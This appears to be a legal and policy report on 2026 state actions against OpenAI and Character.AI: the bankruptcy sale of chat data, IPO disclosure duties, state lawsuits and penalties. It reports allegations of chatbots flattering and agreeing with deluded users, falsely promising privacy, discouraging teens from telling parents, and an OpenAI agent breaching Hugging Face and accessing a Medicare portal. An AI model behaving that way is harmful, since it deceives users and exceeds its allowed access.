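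Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company's data was sensitive and included conversations about mental health with characters posing as therapists (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). In a test by two consumer groups, one such character had promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (states' notice, quoted in Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026)). Investigators could ask ChatGPT whether conversations with it are private, since a false assurance from the chatbot might mislead a user more than anything in a privacy policy.

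In November the court arranged for an independent privacy expert to review the sale. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, announced the appointment for Oregon's attorney general. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) explains that the expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, advises the court on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy. Bankruptcy law provides for this role when a company wants to sell personal data after telling customers it wouldn't.

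Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the first bid for the platform, for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, pointed out that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users. Hong found that the deal neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited how the buyer could use or resell the data.

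On 24 November, California announced that 42 attorneys general had objected. They argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those written by minors. They also cited Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)). They asked the judge to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

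Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* shows that the group consisted of 41 states and the District of Columbia, including New York, Colorado and California. This coalition is separate from the one investigating OpenAI, though both reportedly have the same number of members.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that about $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that the buyer belongs to a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors. Character.AI said Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running and was not a "data buyer". Adults' chats would move with the platform so that adults could keep using their accounts,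 but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

That last condition gives the attorneys general part of what they wanted, though Character.AI did not say their objection was the reason. It also leaves gaps, because a 19-year-old's account may contain chats from age 16, and a child who gave a false date of birth may count as an adult. The buyer would also receive AI models that may have been trained on minors' conversations. The judge still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

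OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the company to transfer personal data to a successor in a reorganisation or bankruptcy, and to show it to possible buyers beforehand. OpenAI's promise never to sell data to advertisers does not rule this out. The runner's message about a sore knee could therefore end up with a company the runner has never heard of. Whether that company had to honour OpenAI's promises might depend on a judge and on which attorneys general objected.

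## What the investigation means for OpenAI's share offering

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when New York served its subpoena. Before the sale, it must publish an S-1, a registration document that describes its business, accounts and risks. The published version will almost certainly mention the states' inquiry, although no single rule clearly requires that yet. OpenAI has since put off the offering until 2027, and none of the reasons it has given involve the subpoena.

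### When OpenAI submitted its draft

On Monday 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share offerings. The subpoena came four days later, on Friday 12 June. Some accounts say five days, which is correct only if counted to Saturday 13 June, when OpenAI confirmed that it had received the subpoena. Others say two days, which doesn't match any of the known dates.

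The date of the submission is unknown. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) gives it only as "recently", whereas its rival Anthropic announced its draft on 1 June, the day it submitted it. StorageNewsletter's *OpenAI Has Confidentially Submitted a Draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) puts OpenAI's submission "on or around May 22" but gives no source. That date may come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026), which reported on 20 May that OpenAI might file "as soon as Friday", 22 May, and that the timing was uncertain. The article is evidence only of a plan, and companies often file later than planned.

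StorageNewsletter also wrote that the states' inquiry came "just days after the filing", which is hard to reconcile with the filing date it gave, three weeks before the subpoena. Quartz dated the filing to June, perhaps because it treated the announcement as the filing.

If Bloomberg's source was right that OpenAI had not yet filed on 20 May, the subpoena came between four days and about three weeks after OpenAI submitted its first draft. Either way, that draft cannot have described the subpoena.

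### Whether the states chose their moment

No public evidence shows that the states timed the subpoena to affect the offering. Dozens of attorney general offices could hardly have formed a coalition and agreed on a list of demands in four days, so the 8 June announcement very probably did not prompt the inquiry, though it might have influenced the day the states delivered the subpoena. The states also had three weeks' notice from Bloomberg's May report that OpenAI hoped to list in the autumn.

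The states stood to gain from the timing, because a company seeking investors has more reason to settle an open investigation. But New York didn't announce the subpoena, as it could have done if it had wanted to alarm investors. Someone told *The Wall Street Journal* about it the same day, though nobody has shown that the source worked for a state. The attorneys general had also been complaining to OpenAI since August 2025, which is enough to explain a June subpoena without the share offering.

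### How confidential review works

In 2012, Congress let companies with annual revenue below about $1 billion submit draft registration documents confidentially. The SEC extended this option to companies of any size in 2017. SEC staff usually send their first comments about four weeks after a company submits its draft. The company replies with a revised draft, and the process often takes several rounds.

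The SEC staff check whether the company has followed the disclosure and accounting rules, not whether ChatGPT is safe or the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", the part of the S-1 that investors receive. Still, the staff may well have seen news of the subpoena and asked OpenAI what it intended to tell investors about it.

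OpenAI must publish its S-1 and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which a company pitches its shares to investors. Anyone can then compare the drafts from before and after 12 June. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after clearing the shares for sale before it releases its staff's comments and the company's replies. For comparison, Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, 21 weeks after submitting its draft.

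Until OpenAI files publicly, federal law forbids it from offering the shares to the public, and the SEC can treat promotional talk as an offer. SEC Rule 135 allows a short notice with basic facts such as the type of securities and the expected timing. OpenAI relied on this rule in June, though its notice was unusually informal: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The company can also privately ask large institutional investors about their interest and continue to publish ordinary business news.

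These rules don't stop OpenAI from answering questions about the subpoena. But its lawyers would probably advise it to say little, since an optimistic remark about the inquiry could look like promotion of the offering now and like a misleading statement later. OpenAI's near-silence since June is therefore weak evidence of how serious the inquiry is.

### The disclosure rules

Most of these rules depend on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would have to redesign ChatGPT could matter more to investors than a near-certain $50 million fine.

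According to Quartz, OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. A hypothetical $1 billion penalty would be less than 3% of that loss. Investors might reasonably worry more about changes to the product, such as limits on advertising or on features that encourage daily use.

Three rules matter most. The accounting rule appears twice in the table because it has separate tests for describing a possible loss and for recording one.

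| Rule | Test | States' inquiry as of December 2026 | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal proceedings | A material case is pending, or a government is known to be contemplating one | Probably need not appear | A lawsuit by the coalition, or notice of one |
| Risk factors | A material fact makes the shares a risky investment | Very likely must appear | An end to the inquiry without any action |
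| Accounts: describe a possible loss | A claim is probable and a loss is at least reasonably possible | Unclear | A formal accusation, or talks about a settlement |
| Accounts: record a loss | A loss is probable and the company can estimate it | No | A settlement offer |

#### Legal proceedings

Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires companies to disclose material lawsuits and similar cases. An investigative subpoena is neither, because it contains no accusation. In 2016 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by investors who complained that the film company Lions Gate had hidden an SEC investigation. The judge held that the company had no duty to disclose it, even though SEC staff had warned the company that they intended to recommend charges.

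Item 103 also covers cases that a government is "known to be contemplating", meaning cases it plans to bring. OpenAI would find it much harder to leave the inquiry out of its disclosures if New York gave it the advance notice that normally precedes a lawsuit under the state's consumer protection law. SEC staff can only recommend a case to the agency's commissioners, but New York's attorney general decides herself whether to sue.

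Nine states have sued OpenAI on their own, and the disclosure question is easier for those lawsuits. They are pending, so the company must describe them if they are material.

#### Risk factors

Item 105 requires a company to explain the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, whether or not anyone has filed a lawsuit. An inquiry by several states into how ChatGPT treats children, handles health data and keeps users coming back seems to easily qualify, since an adverse result could affect OpenAI's costs and how its main product works.

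OpenAI could not just warn investors that regulators "may" investigate it, because an investigation was already under way. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible privacy problems without mentioning one it had already found. The judges reasoned that warning about a risk can mislead people if the problem has already happened.

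#### The accounts

The accounting rule ASC 450-20 sorts possible losses by likelihood. A company must record a loss in its accounts if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company describes it in a note and gives an estimate or explains that it cannot make one. It can usually leave out a remote loss.

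Under a separate test for claims that no one has yet made, the company must describe the potential loss only if a claim is probable and there is a reasonable possibility of an unfavorable outcome. The coalition has made no public claim against OpenAI, so the company's accountants would have to judge how likely one is. States have filed nine separate lawsuits, which makes it harder to call further claims improbable but does not show what the coalition will do.

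It would be very unusual for OpenAI to record a loss now, because the states have named no sum. That can change, as it did for Facebook. In April 2019, before the FTC had sued, Facebook recorded a loss of $3 billion for the agency's inquiry into its privacy practices and estimated that the total could reach $5 billion. It settled for $5 billion three months later.

### Whether OpenAI must disclose the inquiry

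OpenAI may not have to disclose the subpoena in its S-1, although some press accounts have asserted that it does. It has no duty to tell the public anything through an S-1 until it files one publicly, and it would never have to if it abandoned the offering. At present, Item 103 probably doesn't cover the inquiry, and the accounting rule may not either.

The claim is still very likely right as a prediction. Besides Item 105, another SEC rule requires a company to include any material facts needed to keep the rest of the document from being misleading. An S-1 that described OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers and its growing advertising business but omitted an investigation of both would be hard to defend. In another case from 2016, a New York judge let investors sue the hedge fund firm Och-Ziff, which had discussed its legal exposure without mentioning a bribery investigation.

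OpenAI also has little to gain by leaving the investigation out of the S-1. It has already confirmed the subpoena to reporters, so mentioning it would reveal almost nothing new. If OpenAI omitted a material fact that belonged in the filing, buyers of the shares could sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. New York's attorney general, who would know better than any investor what had been left out, could also bring a civil suit without proving intent under the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud law.

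The S-1 could in turn help the states, because companies tend to list every plausible risk in it to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. If OpenAI told investors that its safeguards often fail in long conversations, for example, the states could compare this with what it had told parents. They might not need to wait for publication, since a subpoena for company documents could cover a draft S-1. No report shows that New York has asked for the draft.

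### How Anthropic described a similar inquiry

Anthropic faced a similar question in October 2026, when the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand shortly before the company published its S-1. As in OpenAI's case, investigators wanted documents and had made no public claim for money. Anthropic disclosed the demand the same month. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the company told investors that the FTC was seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

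*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Neither Almazora nor Curi mentions an estimate of those costs. OpenAI could use nearly identical language about the states' investigation and about the demand the FTC sent it in the same month.

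The rest of Anthropic's warnings would also apply to OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that people might sue it for negligence, for breaking consumer protection laws or for failing to warn of dangers, and that it was unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. OpenAI is already arguing about that question in the lawsuits over users' deaths. Anthropic also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

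Anthropic's example is good evidence of what careful lawyers do but weak evidence of what the law requires, because companies often disclose more than they must. Its risk factors ran to about 94 pages, according to Almazora, who cited Reuters. Reuters had seen a shorter confidential version. A paragraph about one investigation can be easy to miss in 94 pages. The SEC expects a summary once the risk factors exceed 15 pages.

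Such a paragraph can also go out of date quickly. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company published its S-1. A week later, Anthropic filed an amended version with its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI would likewise have to update its S-1 if the states sued or settled before it sold any shares.

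In June, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, predicted in Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* that whichever of OpenAI and Anthropic published second could study the other's disclosures and adjust its own. OpenAI now has that advantage. But the states' inquiry may be a year old by the time OpenAI publishes its disclosures, and investors will probably expect more detail than Anthropic gave about a demand it had only just received.

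### Why OpenAI postponed the offering

OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a possible listing as early as autumn 2026 when it announced its draft filing, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026). Later in June, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Quartz, summarising that report, wrote that advisers had given CEO Sam Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and that he refused to accept the lower valuation.

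The advisers pointed to the stock market. Shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had listed that month, had fallen from a peak of $202 to $153 in about a week, and technology shares were volatile. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also cited OpenAI's growing losses. Neither Quartz nor Morningstar mentioned the subpoena as a reason.

OpenAI's executives have since given several accounts of the timing:

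- On 19 August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026)). By then Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, pointed out.
- On 11 September, Altman ruled out 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.
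- On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 and agreed that it could list that year (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Altman's explanation comes closest to the subjects of the subpoena, but he seems to have meant something else. He spoke of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and of cooperation between companies and governments. Garfinkle connected his explanation to the alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the pace of AI development. Garfinkle was sceptical and wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

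The inquiry could have influenced OpenAI privately, since few companies would want to explain a new subpoena from a group of states to investors on a road show. But before the subpoena, OpenAI had already written in its notice of 8 June that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. *The Wall Street Journal* had also reported that Altman and Friar disagreed over the timing, according to Axios. The market, the company's losses and its target price are enough to explain the delay.

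Postponing the offering probably weakens the states' bargaining position for now, because OpenAI has no imminent share sale to protect. Their position could strengthen in 2027, when settling before the road show would let the company give investors a known cost instead of an unresolved investigation.

In the meantime, OpenAI is seeking about $30 billion from private investors, partly in case the listing slips again, Kitson reported. Those investors can ask about the subpoena under a confidentiality agreement. The public may have to wait for the S-1, which could contain the first official account of the inquiry. Even then, OpenAI might not have to list the states involved or publish the subpoena.

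## Why nine states sued without waiting for the joint inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, eleven days before New York served the coalition's subpoena. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, while the joint inquiry was still running. None of the nine is known to have explained publicly why it did not wait. They probably wanted publicity, a court of their choice and a judge who could order OpenAI to disclose documents. By suing early, they had to start with weaker evidence than the coalition may eventually have.

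### What a state gains and loses by suing early

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other, a process called discovery. If OpenAI refuses, the judge already handling the case can punish it, whereas New York would first have to ask a court to enforce its subpoena. But OpenAI could also use discovery to ask Florida, for example, whether state agencies use ChatGPT and what they concluded about its safety. Judges often limit discovery until they have decided whether to dismiss a case, so the first state to sue won't necessarily be the first to get documents.

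A state that sues alone can usually stay in its own courts, before a local jury. Dozens of states suing together would normally have to file in a single federal court, as a large group of them did against Meta in 2023. Florida sued in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents, and demanded a jury trial.

A lawsuit also attracts more attention than a subpoena, because the complaint is public. Eight states sued in October, 20 days before the 3 November election, and six of them (all except Montana and West Virginia) were electing an attorney general. The eight offices must have needed weeks or months to prepare, so the election might explain the date but probably not the decision to sue. Party may also have mattered, since seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (all except Arizona's) and the reported leaders of the joint inquiry are all Democrats. Bernard and Hendrix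 suggest that Meta's settlement with the states in August also encouraged attorneys general to take on large technology companies.

Cost was probably less of an obstacle than it once would have been. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, as Bernard and Hendrix found. Florida had hired a private law firm, Keller Postman. Such firms often work for a share of whatever the state recovers, which gives a small office some of the resources it would otherwise get from a coalition.

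By October the states had another grievance, the breach of Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test in July, which New York's June subpoena could not have covered. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the 15 states that demanded an explanation on 3 August, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). She sued ten weeks later. New York could subpoena OpenAI again about the incident, but only a court could order the company to stop such tests.

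The main disadvantage of suing early is weaker evidence. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegation but has no first-hand knowledge. More than 20 of the 128 footnotes cite a single *New Yorker* article about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the others cite news reports, academic studies, private lawsuits or OpenAI's own website. Florida can start a case with these sources but will need the documents and witnesses behind them to win it.

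An early defeat could also hurt states that waited. A ruling for OpenAI in Arkansas would not bind a New York judge, but OpenAI's lawyers would cite it there.

### Whether the nine belong to the coalition

No known source names any of the nine states as a member of the New York-led inquiry or shows that they used its documents. Florida can't have used anything OpenAI produced in response to that subpoena, because it sued first.

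The other eight sued four months after the subpoena, so they could have seen some of OpenAI's files. But neither *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) nor *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions evidence from the joint inquiry. A member of the inquiry would probably also have needed permission to quote confidential documents in a public complaint. The eight most likely relied on public material, as Florida did.

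### Florida's claims against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's complaint is 83 pages long and names Altman and five OpenAI companies. Four of its ten claims are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act:

- unfair practices, such as releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety tests or age checks;
- unconscionable practices, which Florida says involve one-sided terms that users have no real chance to negotiate;
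- deceptive practices, including false assurances about safety and reliability;
- collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, which Florida calls unfair because it breaks the federal children's privacy law, COPPA.

The other six claims are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms the health or safety of a whole community, such as a polluting factory.

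The deception and unfairness claims look strongest because they closely fit a consumer protection law. The unconscionability claim is weaker, since Florida's main complaint is about safety claims and missing safeguards, not contract terms. It is hard to predict how a Florida court would treat the nuisance claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

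Florida's main factual allegation is that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and capable of almost anything while knowing it was neither. The company's advertisements showed people using it to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but included no warning that it could be wrong. In a social media post aimed at parents, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

Florida also accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. It alleges that the company moved the 2024 launch to the day before a Google release and spent one week on safety testing that needed months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. Proving this would help Florida's case against him personally, because the state's consumer law generally makes an executive liable only for misconduct that he took part in or had the power to control.

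Much of the other material about Altman is weak evidence that OpenAI misled people in Florida. Of the 141 paragraphs of factual allegations, 31 are about his career and management, including disputes at companies he ran or worked for before OpenAI.

Some allegations about children are also weakly supported. Florida gives no source for its claim that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. It cites widespread news coverage as evidence that OpenAI knew about these users, but that may not amount to the actual knowledge that COPPA requires.

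Florida claims that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to prolong conversations, which is more than the public evidence supports. OpenAI has called the sycophancy a mistake, and its launch reviews could show which account is more accurate. The coalition may obtain those reviews before deciding whether to sue, while Florida has to get them through its lawsuit.

### Florida's case so far

Florida expressly said it was bringing no federal claims, evidently to stay in state court. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, and by 13 July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described OpenAI's move as an attempt to keep the case away from a state jury. Florida's claim about children's data probably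 gave OpenAI grounds for the move, since it depends on a federal law.

Florida asked a judge to return its case to state court and won, Dickerson (2026) reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. By then, 15 weeks after Florida sued, the two sides had spent much of the time arguing over which court should hear the case.

On 28 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. He also wants it to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

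The June complaint had not included a request for limits on model development. To justify such limits, Uthmeier's motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

A judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm before the trial. An order to stop making unsupported safety claims would fit a deception case. It is much harder to see how pausing the development of new models would correct something OpenAI told Floridians, and a pause would affect users everywhere.

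Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI has endorsed restrictions itself and that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can support rules for its whole industry without agreeing to a court order that leaves its competitors free to continue. No ruling on the motion has been reported.

Florida is also conducting a separate criminal investigation. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier began an inquiry into OpenAI before he sued and widened it to cover possible crimes. The Florida Attorney General's Office says state prosecutors opened the criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

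The investigation was continuing when Florida sued, and no charges have been reported since. A criminal case would be much harder to win than the civil one. Prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and would normally have to show that someone at the company had a guilty state of mind. In the civil case, Florida only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

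### How the October suits connect agreeableness with deception

The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and then abused it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Their argument also depends on OpenAI's safety assurances, because a friendly manner is not in itself a lie.

The argument is that OpenAI tells people ChatGPT is safe but trains it to agree with them and sound caring. This training makes ChatGPT more likely to endorse a dangerous idea and users more likely to believe it. If OpenAI knows this and doesn't warn them, its assurance is misleading. In experiments, people described a flattering chatbot as objective, which supports the claim that users often don't notice the problem.

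The argument depends heavily on which assurance the states cite. Courts usually don't treat a vague boast as deceptive, and a statement that safety is central to OpenAI's mission may be too vague. The claim about keeping teenagers "safe by default" is more specific, though OpenAI could defend it by pointing to the word "helps".

Florida makes a related but more ambitious argument that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is itself deceptive because it falsely suggests human qualities. Florida anticipates that OpenAI could reply that a reasonable person knows ChatGPT is software, and argues that some people know they are talking to a machine but believe it is conscious. Kentucky had complained about Character.AI's human-like design earlier in 2026, in what Bloomberg Law called the first state action against an AI chatbot.

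Arizona's most serious allegation, which Levy reports, is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities about it. If Arizona can prove this with real conversations, OpenAI will struggle to argue that parents could have protected their children.

### Medical advice, delusions and violence

All nine suits allege that ChatGPT caused similar kinds of harm. Florida's suit describes more individual cases than the press accounts of the October suits do, but most of its examples come from journalists or from families who are suing OpenAI, and no court has found them to be true.

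On medical advice, Florida cites a February 2026 study in which people who used AI chatbots were no better at identifying a medical condition than people who didn't use them. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study supports a claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's value as a medical adviser. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT made people's health worse, since those who used a chatbot did about as well as those who didn't.

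Florida also cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine a herbal supplement with an anti-anxiety drug. His case is a better example of harm, if his parents describe the conversation accurately.

The most detailed case of delusion is that of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one. Florida can therefore connect flattery with revenue, though one sale doesn't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way.

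Some of the allegations concern violence. In the Florida State University case, ChatGPT allegedly explained when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate the handgun. Florida also mentions a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

These cases may also be the hardest to turn into consumer protection claims, because OpenAI made no promise to the people who died, and a killer who got the information he wanted wasn't deceived. The states could argue instead that the violence shows ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI told everyone else it was.

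### What the states want the courts to order

Stan's two accounts and Florida's complaint show how the demands compare:

| | Florida | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | Eight OpenAI companies |
| Laws | Consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | Consumer protection law and a state law on the online privacy of children and teenagers |
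| Money | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages | $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person, repayments to users, and damages |
| Limits on new models | No development without independent safety guardrails | No testing of the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that safeguards work; no self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values |

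Uthmeier wants OpenAI to pay and to change ChatGPT "to ensure there are parental controls", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Florida acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT already has parental controls, but objects that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

In its 73-page complaint, filed in Faulkner County, Arkansas requests a ban on self-improving models, which is the most unusual part of the case. The ban could last indefinitely, because researchers have no accepted test for whether a model will act in line with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. The court would also need to define "self-improving". If the term included any model that helps engineers write code for the next one, the ban could stop much of OpenAI's ordinary research.

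A judge might also doubt that a consumer protection law allows such an order. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company during a test, not a consumer who had relied on OpenAI's advertising. It would be easier to justify requiring outside checks of ChatGPT's safety before OpenAI advertises it as safe. But the breach seems important to several of the states. Fortune's headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), put it ahead of the harm to children.

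### OpenAI's defences

No court is known to have ruled on the substance of any of the nine cases. OpenAI has used several of the following defences against private lawsuits and will probably use them against the states as well:

| Claim | Defence | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers encouraged suicide, violence or delusions | The answers are protected speech | None known in the state cases; in 2025 a federal judge declined to accept a similar argument from Character Technologies |
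| OpenAI is responsible for dangerous content | Federal law shields online platforms from liability for content that others provide | None known in the state cases |
| ChatGPT contributed to deaths | The user, or a criminal, caused the harm | None known in the state cases |
| ChatGPT is a defective product | It is not a product | None known in the state cases; the same 2025 ruling let some product claims proceed |
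| A court must order changes | OpenAI has already added safeguards | None known |

A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's First Amendment defence is most persuasive against demands that would control what ChatGPT can say, such as Florida's request to restrict its use of the first person. The defence would not help OpenAI much if the company's own advertisements were misleading.

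Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue Facebook over another user's post. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are based on other people's writing and on what the user types. But ChatGPT composes the answers itself, so this defence looks weak, except perhaps where ChatGPT quotes a website. Like the free speech defence, it would not cover OpenAI's own promises about safety.

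OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This argument is reasonable if ChatGPT only explained how a common handgun works, which the gunman could have learned elsewhere. It is less convincing in cases like Brooks's, where ChatGPT allegedly kept supplying and confirming false ideas.

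The states have an advantage over the families. Florida can win a penalty for deception without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, if it shows that OpenAI knew or should have known its statements were misleading. Florida would still need to prove causation for its negligence and product liability claims.

In the same motion, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument could defeat Florida's claims about defective design and failure to warn, but not those under the state's consumer protection law. The judge in the Character Technologies case allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations. If a Florida judge did the same, the state could still sue over missing age checks.

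OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to the October suits by pointing to the company's age-specific protections. That defence partly answers Florida's complaint, which alleged that OpenAI had no way to verify users' ages. The complaint didn't mention the age prediction and related identity checks that OpenAI had begun using in January, before the state sued. But people can still use ChatGPT without an account, so Florida was right that a child could avoid giving an age.

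New safeguards matter most when a judge decides whether to order further changes, because the judge will ask whether the harm is likely to continue. OpenAI also takes little legal risk by adding them, since Florida's rules of evidence, like those of most states, generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence.

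## How penalties are counted and what a settlement could require

If a state proves that OpenAI broke its consumer protection law, the maximum civil penalty is the number of violations multiplied by the legal maximum for each. A court can choose a lower amount per violation. Because the statutes fix the maximum, the two sides would argue mostly over how many violations occurred. For example, a court could count one false safety claim made to 100,000 people as one violation or as 100,000.

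### The maximum in three states

New York allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation of its bans on false advertising and on deceptive, unfair or abusive practices. Executive Law 63(12) has no penalty of its own, but Attorney General James can use it to make a company repay customers and give up profits it earned illegally.

California allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law and another $2,500 under its false advertising law, and the state can collect both for the same advertisement. The judge must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the conduct was, along with the company's assets, debts and net worth. OpenAI would be an unusual case because it loses a lot of money, yet investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web.

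Colorado allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Before 2019 the maximum was $2,000, with a limit of $500,000 for a related series of violations. All three states can add more if the conduct harmed older people.

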